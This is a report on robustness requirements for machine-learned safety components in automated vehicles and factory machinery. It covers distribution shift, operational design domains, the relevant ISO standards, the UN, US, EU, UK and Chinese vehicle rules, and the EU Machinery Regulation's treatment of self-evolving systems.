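# Robustness requirements for safety-critical AI in manufacturing and autonomous driving

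## What robustness means for a learned controller

In safety engineering, a system is robust if its performance stays within a stated limit when its inputs or operating conditions vary within a stated range. Robustness has become a practical concern in road transport and manufacturing because control systems in both fields now contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules. A learned component can perform well under the conditions its data came from and badly under others. When it steers a car or moves a machine, poor performance can injure someone, and both vehicle and machinery rules are relevant to this risk.

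A controller can't be tested against this definition until someone specifies the terms. For "robust to fog", that means stating how thick the fog may be, which kind of error counts, and how many errors are too many.

### Four learned systems

A robotaxi has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is engaged. Its perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a list of road users with their positions and speeds, and its planning software uses that list to choose a trajectory. Perception errors therefore affect planning. If the perception software leaves a cyclist off the list, the planning software will not brake for the cyclist.

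In a robot cell, a camera covers the floor around an industrial robot, and a neural network looks for people in the image. When it detects someone within a set distance, the control system slows or stops the robot. This is a safety function, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm. Failing to detect a person is dangerous. False alarms only interrupt production, but enough of them will tempt someone to switch the camera off.

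A learned policy for a robot arm, such as one that picks parts out of a bin, maps camera images and joint positions to the next motion command. The arm's movements change the next image, so a small error can lead the arm into positions that were not in the policy's training data.

In a process plant, a learned controller reads temperatures, pressures and flows and sets valves and heaters. Problems may build up over hours. A reactor can also go on producing heat after its controller has shut down, whereas a robot arm is usually harmless once it stops. A robotaxi falls between the two because it can stop safely in a lay-by but not on a level crossing.

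### Why there is no complete specification

An engineer can write down everything a light curtain, the row of infrared beams in front of many presses, must do: if anything blocks a beam, cut the power within a fixed time. A tester can then check the device against that rule. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for the camera at the robot cell, because it would have to state whether a person is present for every possible array of pixel values. Training examples take the place of the rule. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes training data as in effect an encoding of the requirements. A case missing from the data is therefore also missing from the requirements.

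ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards organisations, acknowledges the gap, listing the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems of verifying such systems. The gap is smaller for some systems than for others. ISO/IEC point out that a model can be transparent and complete enough to check against safety requirements where a known scientific relationship links the key parameters. This may be partly true of a plant controller, since engineers can use heat and mass balances to check its outputs independently, but they have no comparable check for a pedestrian detector.

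Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that when a network mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody can find and repair a faulty line of code, because the network's many parameters have no individually known meaning. A single failed test therefore proves little, and testers have to rely on statistics from many tests.

Some gaps in a system's specification do not come from machine learning. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an automated vehicle passes a row of parked cars and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. If the designers never specified hidden areas that might contain people, the vehicle is unsafe whether its software is learned or hand-written. Ordinary engineering analysis can fill this gap, and it then leads to a requirement that the training set contain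 labelled hidden areas. But no analysis can supply the full list of inputs and correct outputs for the learned component.

### Faults, performance insufficiencies and attacks

A system has a fault when it departs from its own design, as with a cracked lens, a loose wire or code that confuses metres with feet. A performance insufficiency is a limit that can cause a hazard even when the system works as designed. For example, a camera system with a clean lens and correct code may still miss a worker who stands against low sun. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

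For road vehicles, the applicable standard depends on this distinction. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification, which are gaps in the written requirements. Its 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because the specification left them out. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) keeps the same division for learned components and adapts both standards to them.

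The distinction between these insufficiencies and faults is not perfectly sharp. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) acknowledges that the insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but separates them because they need different measures. That seems right in practice. A self-test will detect a dead camera because it sends no signal, but a network that overlooks a worker outputs "no person" in the usual format, with no error code. The remedy is better data, another type of sensor or a narrower permitted use, since replacing the camera with an identical one changes nothing.

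Robustness requirements for safety concern natural variation, such as weather, wear, dust, new products and people who behave unexpectedly. Deliberate attacks, such as altering a stop sign to mislead a network, are a security problem, and ISO assigns attacks on vehicle vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the same distinction in driving tests and sorts natural variation by whether it comes from the environment, the sensor, or the objects in view. One reason to separate attacks from natural variation is that engineers can estimate how often glare and fog occur, but such an estimate does not help against an attacker who picks the worst input on purpose.

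### Distribution shift

Let x stand for an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, and y for the correct answer. The training and test data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), and the cases met in use follow Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. Either distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays put.

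In covariate shift, the inputs change, so Q(x) differs from P(x), but Q(y | x) still equals P(y | x). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be classified as pedestrians. In manufacturing, *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports sensor readings that rose gradually over time in real semiconductor production data. The paper's model estimates the quality of each wafer and has no safety role, but a learned controller that relied on such sensors would receive the same drifting signals.

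With changed frequencies, also called label shift or prior probability shift, Q(y) differs from P(y) while Q(x | y) equals P(x | y). A robotaxi that moves from a suburb to a university district meets many more cyclists, but they look much like those in the training data. In the wafer data, Choi and colleagues saw the quality values themselves rise over the months. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that the distinction from changed inputs is subtle. More cyclists also means more images with cyclists, so the inputs change as well. The two types differ in which conditional distribution stays the same.

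When the relation between inputs and outputs changes, which is called concept shift, Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x), so the same input now requires a different answer. A car with worn tyres must brake earlier for the same view of the road at the same speed. In a plant, the same temperature and flow readings can require a higher heater setting as a catalyst ages. If the inputs look entirely normal, checking them alone will not reveal this kind of shift, so somebody has to compare outputs with what actually happened.

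Real shifts are rarely easy to classify as changes in the inputs or changes in the relation between inputs and outputs. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a monitor for changed relations in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), but notes that unfamiliar inputs can disturb it even when the relation has not changed, because they expose errors the model already had. Where training and deployment inputs do not overlap at all, their relations to the outputs cannot be meaningfully compared, because P(y | x) is undefined for an x that never occurs under P. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing each deployment input with nearby training inputs.

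The origin of a shift also matters, because a furnace that runs hotter and a thermometer that reads high can produce identical numbers but need different repairs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the world from changes in the pipeline that records it. Hodge and colleagues list several causes, including a software module that calculates in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. The learned component receives this ordinary coding fault as a change in its inputs.

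Not every shift does harm. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) reports on road tests that used a classifier to distinguish one week's traffic scenarios from another's when the region and software version were the same. Its average accuracy was 53.4%, barely above chance, while scenarios from different regions differed visibly more. Even a detectable shift may not affect every performance measure equally.

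### How an average hides a failure

Suppose engineers test the camera at the robot cell in June and again in December, each time on 10,000 images that contain a person. In December the sun is lower and shines through a loading door straight into the lens.

| Condition | Images | Found in June | Found in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 9,900 | 9,801 (99%) | 9,801 (99%) |
| Sun through the door | 100 | 95 (95%) | 20 (20%) |
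| All images | 10,000 | 9,896 (99.0%) | 9,821 (98.2%) |

The average falls by less than one percentage point, but in sunlight the camera now misses four out of five people. These misses cluster on clear mornings, probably on the same shift. If a second door raises the sunlit share to a fifth of all images, the average drops to 83.2% (0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 20), even though the network has not changed.

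Wiesbrock shows the same dependence with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, for which a supplier has promised 90% accuracy. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% and passes the classifier, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86% and fails it. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that the mix of test cases must match the mix found where the classifier will be used.

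*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, typically scores a model by its worst group of conditions, such as its worst region. A safety function needs both this worst-group score and the overall failure rate. Representative sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, but it yields only 100 sunlit images in 10,000, a small sample for judging the condition most likely to hurt someone.

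### Five senses of consistency

Consistency is stability of behaviour, and engineers use the word for at least five different properties. A system can have one and lack another.

| Behaviour stays stable across | In driving | In a factory |
|---|---|---|
| The same input, repeated | Two runs on one recording give the same list of road users | The arm policy gives the same command twice for one image and one position |
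| Similar inputs | A slight change in brightness leaves the pedestrian on the list | A little dust on the lens does not hide a kneeling worker |
| Successive moments | A cyclist does not flicker on and off the list between frames | The heater command does not jump while the temperature holds steady |
| Different conditions | The car detects pedestrians about as far away at dusk as at noon | The camera finds people equally well on day and night shifts |
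| Successive software versions | A new version still handles the junctions that the old one handled | After retraining on a new part, the arm still grips the old ones |

A learned controller can fail even the first row's requirement by giving different outputs for the same input. Some policies choose their actions at random from a set of likely ones, and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. Consistency across similar inputs is harder still. Nolte and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the strong nonlinearity of learned models, which lets them fit almost any relation but also lets a slight change of input alter the output sharply. ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement from one version to the next undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined.

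A system can be consistently wrong, as when a camera fails to detect the same worker in every frame, on every run and in every version. Some variation is also desirable. For example, a car should drive differently when it becomes foggy.

### The operational design domain and what counts as unusual

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which designers intend a system to work, including roads, weather, speeds, lighting and tasks. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), prescribes a hierarchical format for writing one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) lists the format's top-level categories as scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. The standard uses a separate term, the target operational domain, for the conditions where the vehicle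 will run, which may be harsher than the vehicle can handle.

The document also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which applies the idea to farm machinery, describes two modes in an industry format called OpenODD. Restrictive mode excludes anything unmentioned, while permissive mode includes it. If a domain lists rain and fog but not snow, driving in snow is forbidden in restrictive mode and allowed in permissive mode. For a robot cell, the entries might be lighting, floor colour, work clothing and the number of people nearby. A plant controller would need ranges for raw materials, temperatures and production rate.

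A learned component can fail even on inputs inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but the detector may also not have learned some European signs. It may have missed a rare sign because few training images showed it, or another sign because of how the developers set up the training, even though the data covered it.

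"Unusual" can mean a single rare condition, such as an overturned lorry or a worker in a silver heat-protection suit. It can also mean a rare combination of ordinary conditions. Suppose one in 20 encounters with pedestrians happens in low sun, one in 10 on a wet road, one in 4 with a pedestrian in a dark coat, and one in 20 with a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. If these were independent, all four would coincide once in 16,000 encounters. A test set of that size would contain about 800 encounters in low sun and 1,600 on wet roads, but quite possibly none with all four conditions. The conditions are probably not independent, since low sun, wet roads and dark coats are all more common in winter. Wiesbrock criticises earlier formal descriptions of operating conditions for recording which conditions exclude each other but otherwise treating them as uncorrelated.

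## Finding which rules apply to an automated vehicle

Anyone who specifies or approves an automated vehicle must identify the law that binds the manufacturer before writing a robustness requirement. The first question is what the vehicle does, which determines whether driver-assistance or automated-driving rules apply. The next is where it will be sold, which determines the responsible authority and whether that authority acts before or after the vehicle goes on the road. Technical standards come last, because the law mostly sets outcomes and leaves the method to the standards.

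### What the vehicle does

Cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves fall under different rules depending on whether the driver has to watch the road throughout. If so, the car has a driver-assistance system and falls under Regulation No. 171 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), under which the driver stays responsible for the vehicle. A car with an automated driving system falls under the new UN rules described below.

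Many laws also use the driving automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the system drives, but a user must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system needs no human to take over within its operational design domain.

Suppose a carmaker puts the same pedestrian detector into a Level 2 car and a Level 4 car. When the detector misses someone, an attentive driver in the Level 2 car may still brake. Nobody in the Level 4 car is watching, so the same miss rate is more dangerous there. The manufacturer therefore needs a stricter requirement or a second sensor for the Level 4 car.

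The new UN Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on a site that catalogues UN vehicle papers. A driverless tug that never leaves a factory floor is a machine, so machinery law applies to it.

### Two UN texts with different dates

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UNECE body in which governments negotiate vehicle rules, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts, one for each of two treaties.

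UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose parties recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer that gains approval in one country need not start again in another that applies the regulation. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty, which accommodates countries with other systems. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 treaty. The two regulations impose largely the same duties, but the global one is a template for national law. According to the US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the global regulation, and to give written notice if it cannot.

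The votes on Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and Regulation No. 185 took place in the same June session, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records, but their legal dates differ. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has existed since that vote, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law. Under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July 2026, Regulation No. 185 will be adopted and enter into force about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice. UN News (2026) had expected entry into force roughly a month after the vote, but for No. 185 the treaty notice is the document to rely on.

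### What a manufacturer has to do

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks during development, production and use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, adds that internal and external auditors must check these procedures periodically.

The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and road trials. Simulation can cover many more variations than track tests, but a simulator that renders glare or spray wrongly will give misleading results. The manufacturer must therefore explain the limits of its simulation tools and show that the tools are credible.

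Authorities can ask for further confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows these tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. The boundary tests may be the most informative about robustness. A car that drives well in light fog may still fail to detect when the fog has become too thick for it, and a test in light fog will not reveal this.

On the road, the duties depend on the situation:

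- **Nominal situations** are ordinary traffic. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, comply with traffic rules and avoid causing a collision.
- **Critical situations** include a child running out too close for the car to stop. If the system cannot avoid a collision, it must try to make it less severe.
- **Failure situations** arise when part of the system stops working, for example when a lidar unit loses power. The system must respond safely, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a stop.

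After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. The vehicle must also carry a recorder for safety-related driving data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objected that the draft's reporting thresholds were too broad. An injury that needs "medical attention" could be one treated with a bandage at a pharmacy, and slight damage to a sensor may lead to a tow-away.

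The description of the operational design domain is the part closest to a robustness requirement. Sidley lists its contents as geographic limits, types and conditions of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A proposal for the guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, refers to dependencies between these attributes and between their values. For instance, a manufacturer might permit driving at 100 km/h and driving in heavy rain, but not both at once. This partly addresses Wiesbrock's complaint that formal descriptions of operating conditions ignore correlations, although a list of permitted combinations does not show how often each one occurs.

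### Leaving the operational design domain

A system that cannot continue safely has to reach a minimal risk condition, which the UN texts call a "mitigated risk condition". This is a stable state, usually a stop. In a September 2026 UK paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the reasons for entering this state include leaving the operational design domain, collisions, faults, remote shutdown and a user's failure to take over. The paper leaves some questions about what happens next unsettled, including when the feature should deactivate and what the recorder should store after the vehicle has left its domain.

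Timing is the main difficulty in cars that rely on a user to take over. Suppose a car enters dense fog while using a motorway feature that is not meant for it. The system could ask the user to drive, but a user who has been reading may need more time than the situation allows. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the rules explicitly require a fallback to the minimal risk condition when too little time remains for a safe handover. Until governments adopt such a clause, manufacturers would be wise to include it in their own requirements.

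The regulation states when the vehicle must stop but leaves how and where largely to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which the vehicle should stop fully with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights flashing. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a nearby parking space.

In a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that manufacturers do not have to report a vehicle that reaches the required state in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. This gap matters for a vehicle that might stop on a level crossing. In July 2026 the drafting group postponed further work on stopping places that may have contributed to a collision. For now, the people who specify the vehicle have to list the places where it must not stop.

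### Why there are few pass/fail thresholds

Japan's delegate, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. One reason is that the same text has to cover both motorway features and city robotaxis, in countries with different approval systems. Another is that engineers could tune a learned component to pass a fixed list of tests without improving its behaviour in any other conditions.

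The main benchmark is therefore qualitative, requiring the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance objected that nobody has defined this baseline or how to demonstrate that a system meets it, and asked for measurable criteria based on specific scenarios. Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs recommends no particular method. Manufacturers choose their own and should explain how they applied the comparison.

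The Alliance makes a sound point about measurement, although it represents companies that would have to comply and prefers rules that fit US self-certification. Two manufacturers could reach opposite conclusions about the same robotaxi if one compared it with average drivers across all weather and the other with attentive drivers in rain. But a short list of scenario thresholds would miss rare combinations of conditions. An approver probably needs both a stated reference driver and separate results for the conditions most likely to cause harm.

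Guidance on how much testing is enough is just as open. One proposal suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the behaviours the vehicle must master, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, but says none of these is enough alone. For tests of the fallback response, the European Commission's proposal encourages manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios and removes references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, so an approver who wants confidence limits on a failure rate will have to ask for them.

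The UK has also found mismatches within Regulation No. 185, where some requirements have no corresponding assessment provision and vice versa. The guidance cannot add duties to fill these gaps, and the drafting group does not expect it to be adopted until March 2027. Amendments will take longer because the second phase of drafting runs until January 2029.

### The United States: certification by the manufacturer

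No US authority approves a car model before it goes on sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be objective. In March 2026 Sidley noted that the US still had no federal regulation comparable to the EU's rules for automated driving systems.

The existing standards can still affect an automated vehicle, since some assume a human driver. NHTSA has examined how 81 of them apply to new designs, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment* on that research. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports that commenters named requirements for manual controls as a possible obstacle, and that NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026 to remove obsolete text. These changes may make it easier to sell a car without a steering wheel, but they do not show whether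 its perception works in heavy rain.

The UN safety case fits this system badly because it requires an assessor's judgement, whereas US law requires an objective test. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and on 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation that is due to run for a year. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and verification methods.

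Most federal control therefore comes after release. NHTSA collects incident reports on automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, and in 2026 it sought to renew the scheme for three years with lighter reporting duties. Manufacturers must also recall vehicles that have a safety-related defect, and NHTSA can order a recall even if the vehicle meets every federal standard. For example, a robotaxi that repeatedly fails to detect people in low sun can be recalled, even though no federal standard specifies how many people it must detect.

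States add their own rules. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, while the state's Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which would expand NHTSA's authority and is intended to replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. Unless Congress passes such a law, a company has to check the rules of each state it enters.

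### The EU, the UK and China

In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The central text for fully automated vehicles is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It is already in force, so a company seeking approval in 2026 has to use it rather than wait for Regulation No. 185. The European Commission (2026) amended the 2022 regulation on 3 March 2026 to add technical specifications for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself.

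The EU AI Act leaves vehicles largely to type-approval law. A manufacturer whose new technology conflicts with EU vehicle rules can apply for an exemption. It must explain the conflict, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and present test results showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require.

A company may need its robustness evidence earlier in the EU than in the US. An EU approval authority can ask before the first sale how the vehicle copes with snow or a dirty lens. In the US, a federal investigator may be the first to ask, after a crash, though a state may ask earlier when it issues a permit. A company selling in both markets gains little by preparing a separate set of robustness tests for each, because authorities in either market can ask the more demanding questions.

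The UK has its own framework law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but a manufacturer cannot work out all its UK duties from the Act alone because much of the detail is still to come. *UN automated driving regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, lists type approval, authorisation, operator licensing and in-use monitoring among the areas that need secondary legislation, guidance or regulatory processes.

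China has moved from the UN draft to a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's delegate had told UN colleagues in January that the national rules would follow the global draft but add more detailed provisions. The stopping rules are an example. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Level 3 vehicle must aim to stop safely at the roadside without blocking traffic, but may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. An engineer can test this ranking more directly than the open-ended UN provision, although "safe area" is still open to interpretation.

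### How three standards divide the work

None of these laws specifies how to analyse a camera or build a training set. The UN texts don't prescribe a particular technology, and delegates have only begun to discuss whether learned systems need their own provisions. Japan raised the issue in October 2026 for end-to-end systems, in which one learned model performs the whole driving task from perception to decisions. In its paper, Japan cited limited visibility into these systems' decisions and difficulty in reproducing their behaviour and tracing the causes of accidents. Manufacturers turn mainly to three ISO documents for methods.

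If a robotaxi fails to brake for a cyclist on a wet evening, one or more of three standards can apply, depending on the causes. ISO 26262 applies if a memory error corrupted the camera image, and ISO 21448 applies if spray hid the cyclist from a working camera. If the network missed the cyclist because its training data contained hardly any spray, ISO/PAS 8800 provides the methods for finding and correcting that weakness in the data.

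ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and hardware measures. Without a driver, the third rating usually gets worse because fewer people can correct an error. The resulting measures can protect the computer that runs a network, for instance by detecting memory errors. The other two documents are needed because these measures cannot show that the network has learned to recognise cyclists.

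ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. This gives four areas, illustrated here with a robotaxi and cyclists:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: tests show that the car brakes in time for a cyclist in light rain | Area 2: tests show that the car brakes too late when a lorry's spray hides the cyclist |
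| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered a cyclist in carnival costume, but the car would brake in time | Area 3: nobody has noticed that the car overlooks a cyclist carrying a large mirror |

Engineers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. They reduce area 2 by improving the system or narrowing its permitted use, for example by lowering the speed limit in heavy spray. They reduce area 3 by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, which they can treat like those in area 2 once found. Nobody can count the scenarios left in area 3, so engineers have to estimate the remaining risk from the search results and from driving in representative conditions.

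ISO 21448 leaves it to the manufacturer to choose and justify the criterion for acceptable risk. The standard's scenario areas also change over time. If delivery riders start using a new kind of cargo bike, the network may handle it badly, which would enlarge area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) without any change to the car. The standard therefore includes monitoring in the field, and a release decision is valid only while its assumptions about traffic hold.

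### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800 begins with the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis assigns to an AI system. Engineers refine these requirements into properties they can check on the learned component for a defined range of inputs. For example, "Detect pedestrians in time to stop" might become a maximum miss rate at a given distance, with separate limits for darkness and rain. The document treats robustness as one such property but does not prescribe a figure for it, so two manufacturers can both follow it and arrive at different permitted miss rates. An approver therefore has to examine the reasoning behind the number.

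The document treats data as something to engineer, with a life cycle of requirements, design, collection, checking and maintenance. For the cyclist in spray, the team would state which speeds, distances and kinds of spray the data must include, check the labels, and keep test recordings separate from training recordings. If frames from one drive end up in both sets, the network may score well simply because it was trained on almost the same scenes.

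Architectural measures limit the effects of errors that remain after training. A designer can combine sensors with different weaknesses, check the network's output against a simpler calculation, or add a separate run-time monitor that can trigger a fallback. These measures help only if they do not fail in the same situations as the network. Two networks trained on the same dry-weather data may both miss a cyclist in the rain, so their agreement is weak evidence that the road is clear.

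After release, manufacturers need to continue monitoring by gathering field data and looking for unexpected errors or changed conditions. They also need to reassess the component when its data or model changes. These activities support an assurance argument for the AI system, which can form part of the vehicle's safety case. At the UN, the Netherlands proposed a comparable management system for AI in October 2026. The proposal would regulate company processes for data, model development and change control, but would not set AI test procedures for each product.

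ISO uses a publicly available specification (PAS) to publish guidance quickly, and requires less consensus for it than for a full International Standard. A PAS is valid for up to three years, and ISO can extend it once by up to three more. After that, ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, so a vehicle programme that starts now may outlast the current text.

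Like ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A carmaker can require its camera supplier to follow it, and a manufacturer can cite it in a safety case. The contract or safety case should name the edition and the applicable clauses, because "developed in line with ISO/PAS 8800" does not specify which data the supplier checked or what error rate it accepted.

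## Finding which rules apply to a factory machine

The rules for a factory machine depend mainly on whether its learned component performs a safety function or could endanger people by failing. Much lighter rules apply to a component that meets neither condition, even if it uses the same kind of camera and network as one that meets either.

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or the non-safety side of quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

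### Three components in one factory

A camera that inspects door handles for scratches isn't a safety component, because nobody gets hurt if it misses one. The same camera would be a safety component if a lathe relied on it to confirm that a workpiece is firmly clamped before the spindle starts, because missing a loose clamp could let the lathe throw the workpiece at the operator. A camera that inspects brake discs for cracks is harder to classify. A missed crack could injure a motorist months later, and the definition of a safety component is not limited to protecting people near the machine. A manufacturer that treats such a camera as ordinary quality control should record its reasons.

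A person-detection camera that stops a robot is a safety component by any reading, since it exists to protect people.

A learned policy that moves a robot arm serves production, but a bad command could drive the arm into someone. A conventional safety system around the arm might include a fence, an interlocked gate and a safety controller that cuts the power if the arm moves too fast or leaves its zone. If this system stops every dangerous movement, a failure of the policy endangers nobody. But a limit on the arm's position would not stop the arm from releasing a heavy casting in mid-swing and throwing it over the fence. The manufacturer therefore has to check the conventional system against each hazard the policy could cause. The definition leaves open whether to judge the policy's failure with the other safeguards working or without them.

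For an AI system to be "high-risk" under the AI Act as a safety component, the product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026). A UK government memorandum clarifies that this condition also covers products whose manufacturer may skip the third party by following certain standards. The memorandum is included in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies. Machinery law therefore determines which products can be high-risk.

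### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines and separately sold safety components, including software. A company that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has the same duties as a company that sells robot cells.

The manufacturer must assess the risks and then meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. Several of them bear on robustness:

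- Control systems must withstand the intended operating stresses and both intended and unintended external influences.
- Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- The risk assessment must set the limits of each safety function. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.

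Low sun on the lens of a person-detection camera is an external influence, so the manufacturer has to deal with it. The last requirement is difficult for a network to meet because it gives no error signal when glare hides someone, so the design needs another way to detect the glare. None of these requirements sets a numerical limit, so the manufacturer has to decide how much glare the camera must tolerate.

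For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, confirms that a third party must always take part in assessing the six categories in Part A. This third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Manufacturers may assess these without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards, European standards that the Commission has formally listed as a way to meet the law.

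This option may be unavailable at first. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) record that in April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing standards under the new Regulation. Until a listed standard covers learned detectors, their makers will need a notified body even under Part B.

### Two readings of "self-evolving"

Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The European Union did not define "self-evolving", although this category determines whether a notified body must be involved.

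On the broad reading, any trained model that performs a safety function qualifies. The testing company Intertek (2025) takes this view, arguing that the sophisticated behaviour matters, regardless of whether the model learned it before sale or keeps learning afterwards. On the narrow reading, only a model that keeps learning in use qualifies, because a network frozen before sale no longer evolves.

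Parts of the text support the narrow reading. Annex III refers to a machine's "learning phase" and requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of its behaviour over its life. If every trained model qualified, the word "self-evolving" would also add little to "machine learning".

But the narrow reading would leave the category almost empty. Few companies would sell a protective device that retrains itself, and DGUV Test, the testing and certification body of Germany's accident insurers, has a principle that continuously learning systems must not dangerously affect safety functions. The Regulation's criteria for Part A also include missing standards and uncertain methods of risk assessment, which are problems for frozen networks as well.

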